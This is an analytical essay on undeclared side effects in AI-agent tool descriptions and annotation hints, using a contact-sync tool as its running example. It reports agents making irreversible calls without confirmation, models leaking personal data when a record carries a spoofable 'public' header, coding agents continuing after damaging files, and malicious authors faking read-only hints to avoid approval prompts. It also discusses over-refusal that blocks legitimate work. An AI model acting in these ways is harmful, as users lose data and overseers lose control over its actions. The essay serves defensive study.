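The audit therefore estimates the product of two terms, but not either one separately. The next table shows very different situations that fit the same 2.8%. The table assumes that descriptions of tools without such side effects never mention any.

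| Tools with such a side effect (the risk before reading) | Share of their descriptions that omit it | Risk after reading a description that mentions none |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 93% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 28% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

The estimated risk after reading a description without a warning varies less than twofold, so the audit gives a usable figure for an average tool. How much the missing warning should reassure an agent varies far more. It offers almost no reassurance if authors almost never disclose side effects, but it lowers the estimated risk from 50% to about 5% if nearly all of them do.

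The average risk across all tools rarely applies to a particular tool, because its name alone shifts the odds. `calculate_sum` is unlikely to change anything, while a tool that syncs contacts has to write to at least one list. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of contact-syncing tools can delete contacts. We don't know how many of those tools have descriptions that mention deletion. If 90% do, a description that reads only "Sync contacts" lowers the risk to 4%, but if only 10% do, the risk stays at 28%.

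The agent may not need to know the exact chance of a loss. If asking the user takes perhaps ten seconds and rebuilding a lost address book might take a working day, then asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a loss exceeds about 1 in 2,900. Both 4% and 28% are far above that. The agent also cannot rely on the server to ask for confirmation, since Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step there.

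The missing measurement matters more for the many calls with modest stakes, where an agent that always asked for approval would tire its user. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that people who get frequent approval prompts often start approving everything blindly.

### Thirty connected tools

The risk for one tool is small, but agents often have dozens. If each of 30 tools independently had a 2.8% chance of an undeclared side effect, the chance of at least one would be:

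```
1 − (1 − 0.028)^30 ≈ 0.57
```

This is the chance that such a tool is available to the agent. It doesn't measure the chance of damage, because a tool can have side effects only when the agent calls it.

The 57% also assumes that undeclared side effects occur independently across tools. But tools come in groups, and one author's habits or template can affect a whole server. In the extreme case, the 30 tools come from three servers with ten tools each, and either all or none of a server's tools have an undeclared side effect. The chance that the agent has at least one such tool then falls to 1 − 0.972^3, or about 8%. The expected number of such tools is still 0.84, but the agent usually has none and occasionally has ten.

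Real servers lie somewhere between these extremes. The audit covered about 8.7 tools per server and flagged 9.93% of all tools for some inconsistency. If the faults had fallen independently on servers of equal size, about 60% of servers would have had at least one, but only 35% did. Some of that gap comes from differences in server size, and the rest comes from faults clustering on particular servers.

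For the agent's user, the choice of servers therefore matters more than the number of tools. Another tool from a server already in use probably adds less new risk than a first tool from an unknown author. An agent that catches one false description has reason to doubt the server's others, because 78% of the tools flagged in the audit shared a server with at least one other flagged tool.

### Sentences that would answer the questions about `sync_contacts`

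The agent could not tell from the description "Sync contacts" which way the contacts would be copied, whether any would be deleted, who would receive them, or whether the sync could be undone. A short sentence could answer each question. The answers below and the service ExampleCloud are invented.

| Open question | Sentence that would answer it | Nearest hint |
|---|---|---|
| Which way do the contacts travel? | "Copies contacts from this phone to the user's ExampleCloud account." | None |
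| Does it delete anything, and what is `mode`? | "`merge` only adds and updates; `mirror` also deletes online contacts that are missing from the phone." | `destructiveHint: true`, which doesn't identify the dangerous mode |
| Who receives the data? | "Sends names, numbers and addresses to ExampleCloud and nobody else." | `openWorldHint: true`, which doesn't name a recipient |
| Can the user undo it? | "Keeps a backup for 30 days, which `restore_contacts` can bring back." | None |
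| Is it safe to repeat after a dropped connection? | "Repeating a sync with the same contacts changes nothing further." | `idempotentHint: true` |

The five sentences total fewer than 400 characters, well within Claude Code's default limit. An agent that read them while setting up a new phone would have good reason to avoid `mirror`, because using it with an empty phone would delete everything in the account.

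Warnings in a tool's description deserve more trust than reassurances. An author has little reason to invent a deletion, so a warning about `mirror` is much more likely to appear if the tool deletes contacts than if it doesn't, and it is probably true. But a careless or dishonest author could easily write "and nobody else", just as an honest one would, so that phrase is weaker evidence.

The same asymmetry suggests that an agent could act on an unverified warning immediately, because unnecessary caution does little harm. It would need more evidence before becoming less careful in response to a reassurance.

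### Missing, default and chosen hints

When servers annotate either all their tools or none, as in Afsar's sample, a missing hint is almost no evidence of how risky an individual tool is. The protocol's pessimistic defaults are a rule for acting without information, and they aren't evidence that an unannotated tool is more likely to destroy data.

Publishers can also set hints without considering each tool individually. In Trofimov and Novikov's census of remote servers, a single publisher supplied 44,227 of the 98,291 tools (45%), all with values for all four hints. Without that publisher, the share of tools with at least one hint falls from 74.0% to 52.8%, and the share with the most common combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) falls from 39.9% to 7.3%. The publisher's values may well be right if the tools are lookups, but they look like one template decision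 applied to thousands of tools. An agent that counted them as thousands of separate judgements would be far too confident.

A hint that someone chose for a particular tool is better evidence, but the definition doesn't record who chose it or why.

Yao and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how much a reassuring hint is worth. They used a program to find possibly destructive tools in the official registry, and then had language models read the code of a sample. The weighted results imply that about 5.4% of the destructive tools had a hint marking them as read-only or non-destructive. About 17% of the tools that turned out not to be destructive had one too. A reassuring hint was therefore about three times as common on the harmless tools:

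```
0.17 / 0.054 ≈ 3.1
```

If half of such tools were destructive, the hint would lower the chance that one of them is destructive from 50% to about 24%. That is useful, but not enough to justify skipping confirmation before an irreversible call.

The estimate has two weaknesses. It covers only tools that a program had flagged as suspicious, and when Yao and colleagues added the destructive tools their program had missed, the share with a reassuring hint rose to at least 10.6%. Their definition of "destructive" is also broader than the protocol's. It includes sending messages and moving money, whereas `destructiveHint` contrasts destructive updates with additive ones. An author could honestly mark an email tool as non-destructive because it only adds a message, even though sending an email can't be undone.

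The ratio also holds only if authors are honest. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, hosts may approve read-only tools without asking the user, which gives a malicious author a strong reason to set `readOnlyHint` to true. If every malicious tool has the hint and only some harmless tools do, the hint slightly raises the probability that a tool is malicious. This is a practical reason to follow the specification's rule that hosts treat annotations from untrusted servers as untrusted.

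Even an accurate hint may have no effect. The model may never receive it, and Yao and colleagues found that a hint marking a tool as destructive did not change how 39 of 41 open-source hosts and agent kits handled an ordinary call.

### Experiments that supply the missing warning

Two experiments in 2026 added risk information to the text that the model reads. They give opposite impressions of how much this helps, mainly because they tested different models on different problems.

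#### Security guidance

Shi, Fu and colleagues, who had found security guidance in only 7% of tool descriptions, published a system called SpellSmith in July 2026 that adds it. SpellSmith examines a tool's name, description and input schema. It then writes a longer description covering four points:

- the sensitive operation that the tool can perform
- the parameters that an attacker might control
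- the likely types of vulnerability
- the requests that the model should refuse

An optional reflection step makes the model reconsider the user's request and its own arguments before the call runs.

The researchers tested this with 792 attack prompts based on real vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Many prompts used known tricks to disguise a harmful request. The table shows how often GPT-4o carried out the attacks.

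| Risk information in the description | Success rate without reflection | Success rate with reflection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| A general statement about this class of vulnerability | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| A warning about the wrong vulnerability | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| A warning about the vulnerability that SpellSmith identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

The warning text alone prevented most of the attacks, without any change to the server's code. But a warning about the wrong vulnerability achieved 94% of the same reduction, so most of the benefit must have come from making the model more cautious rather than from telling it what was wrong with the tool.

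SpellSmith also has no access to the server's code. It infers the risks from the same definition the model already had, so its warnings state conclusions the model could in principle have reached alone. SpellSmith could guess that a tool called `sync_contacts` handles personal data, but it couldn't discover that the tool uploads contacts to an advertising company.

Reflection alone did better than any description alone. A host could add a reflection step without waiting for thousands of tool authors to improve their descriptions.

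The main gap in the evaluation is that both of the paper's metrics count successful attacks, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. The metrics don't show how often the added warnings would stop legitimate work, which an ordinary user needs to know. The test also used a single model from 2024. It assumed an honest server and an attacker who controls the prompt, so it doesn't cover a well-meaning user whose tool does something unexpected.

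#### Declared effects

Kovalenko and Redchych came closer to that situation in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (October 2026). They built EffectWorld, a simulated environment where every tool has an accurate label for its effect, and each label implies a rule of conduct.

| Effect | Meaning | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result and touches nothing | Don't call it when the answer is already known |
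| Read | Looks at data without changing it | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that a later call can correct | Read the data first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

The labels are based on the consequences of a call. Sending an email is labelled destructive because the recipients will have read it. `sync_contacts` would also be labelled destructive, because of its deletions and the data it sends to others.

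The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on tasks with 18 office tools. They then tested it on 547 shopping tasks with 17 tools it had never encountered, some of which spent money or cancelled orders. The instructions required the agent to confirm before any irreversible action.

| Version of the model | Irreversible calls without confirmation |
|---|---|
| Before training | 7 |
| Trained without effect labels in the descriptions | 24 |
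| Trained with effect labels in the descriptions | 19 |

Training had eliminated such calls on the familiar office tools, but this improvement did not extend to the shop. With the labels added, the calls there fell from 24 to 19, a drop small enough to be chance. The share of purchase tasks the model completed correctly, which required asking first, rose from 32% to 50%. The labelled version was still more reckless than the model had been before any training.

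Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the model had learned to associate confirming with particular tool names. They had tried to prevent this by renaming the office tools in a third of the training examples, but that was evidently too few. Because they introduced the renaming and the labels together, the result doesn't show what the labels contributed.

None of the versions described in the experiment gives the untrained model the effect labels, though that setup would most closely match an existing agent whose tools get better descriptions. The models also had at most four billion parameters, and a larger one might follow a label far more reliably. Still, the result shows that giving a model an accurate label doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it.

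#### A reassuring label

Reassuring wording may influence agents more than it should. Mahapatra (2026), in *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*, tested labels on customer records rather than tools. Each model read an invented support record, then either sent a message to an outside agent or stopped. The instructions forbade sending confidential or sensitive content without authorisation. Only the record's header varied. The table shows how often, out of 40 runs, the model copied personal details into the message.

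| Model | "Confidential" header | No header | "Public - OK to share" header |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 5 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models rarely shared unlabelled records, so the experiment couldn't show whether the confidential header reduced sharing. The public header had a large effect on one model and none on another. Following the public header isn't necessarily a mistake, since a record that really is public may be fine to share, but it is risky because anyone able to edit the record could have added the header.

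There were only ten different records, and results for records may not apply to tools. But if models respond to "read-only" in a tool description as Claude Sonnet 5 did to "public", the least trustworthy kind of statement would have the largest effect on their behaviour.

### Better declarations or independent checks

Researchers disagree about where most of the effort should go. Some think tool authors should declare much more, in a form that software can use. Others think nobody should rely on such declarations until the code has been inspected or the tool has been observed running.

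The first argument for declarations is that agents need some information that only the service has. An agent that loses its connection while paying an invoice can't tell whether the payment went through. If it tries again, it may pay twice, and if it requests a refund, it may get money back for a payment that never happened. Caution doesn't solve this unless the service offers a way to check the first payment and the agent knows about it. Trofimov and Novikov therefore propose standard contracts that would provide this kind of information for every tool.

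Declarations would also let hosts be cautious with fewer approval prompts. Yao and colleagues calculated the effect of hosts asking for approval of every tool without a reassuring hint. Across 25 applications, destructive tools would run without human approval in 5.4% of host-tool combinations, down from 60.7%. But harmless tools would trigger a prompt in 82.6% of combinations, up from 32.5%. Most of those extra prompts would disappear if developers annotated harmless tools correctly. That could also protect people from dangerous tools, because users who see fewer prompts are more likely to read them.

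The objection is that a declaration is still a claim by the tool's author. Trofimov and Novikov explicitly exclude from their model tools that are declared reversible but aren't. An undeclared upload is such a case. Requiring authors to declare uploads would prompt those who forgot to mention one, but an author who wanted to conceal an upload would leave the new field blank.

Zhong and colleagues make a strong case for watching what software does. They studied 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or exposed files, or that had flaws which could let them do so. Neither users nor agents could reliably predict a command's effects from its text. Filters that looked for dangerous commands failed because many commands can delete a file, and because a harmless-looking command can run a script that does. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing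 had gone wrong. (These are reports of failures, so they can't show how often agents fail.)

Their alternative is a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It shows the agent what each command did to the files and lets it undo the changes. The researchers prepared 11 tasks, each with a hidden destructive side effect, and the agents noticed and reversed it in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and needed fewer decisions from the user.

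Unlike improving the text, this works even when every description is wrong. But it only covers files on the user's machine, so it can't recall an email or restore contacts that a remote service has deleted. Checking source code has a similar limit, because much of a remote tool's work happens in software the auditor can't read.

The two positions are partly compatible, since a check needs a claim to compare with the tool's behaviour. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) proposes "effect contracts" that list which resources a tool may access, what data it may send and to whom, and what it may change. Software could compare this list with the user's permissions before each call. This check would block legitimate work if the contract listed too much, or let harm through if it listed too little. A contract would also go out of date if the tool began forwarding data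 to another company under the same name and parameters. The paper therefore suggests testing contracts with program analysis, records of past runs and comparisons between versions.

How much declarations could achieve without such tests depends on why tool authors omit side effects. Shi, Zhang and colleagues counted mismatches regardless of intent, and nobody has measured what share of them is deliberate. If nearly all are oversights, a required field and an automatic reminder would fix many of them. But any deliberate ones are likely to be among the most harmful, and only a check would find them. Declarations therefore look like the better first step for ordinary mistakes, but a claim of safety that would let an agent skip a confirmation needs independent evidence.

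For a remote `sync_contacts`, that support may not exist. The agent can still reduce the possible loss without resolving the uncertainty. It could export a copy of the online address book with a different tool, which would make a deletion recoverable, or try the sync on a test account with two invented contacts, which would reveal a deletion early. Neither step would show whether the provider passes the contacts on to another company, so the user has to rely on what the provider says about that.
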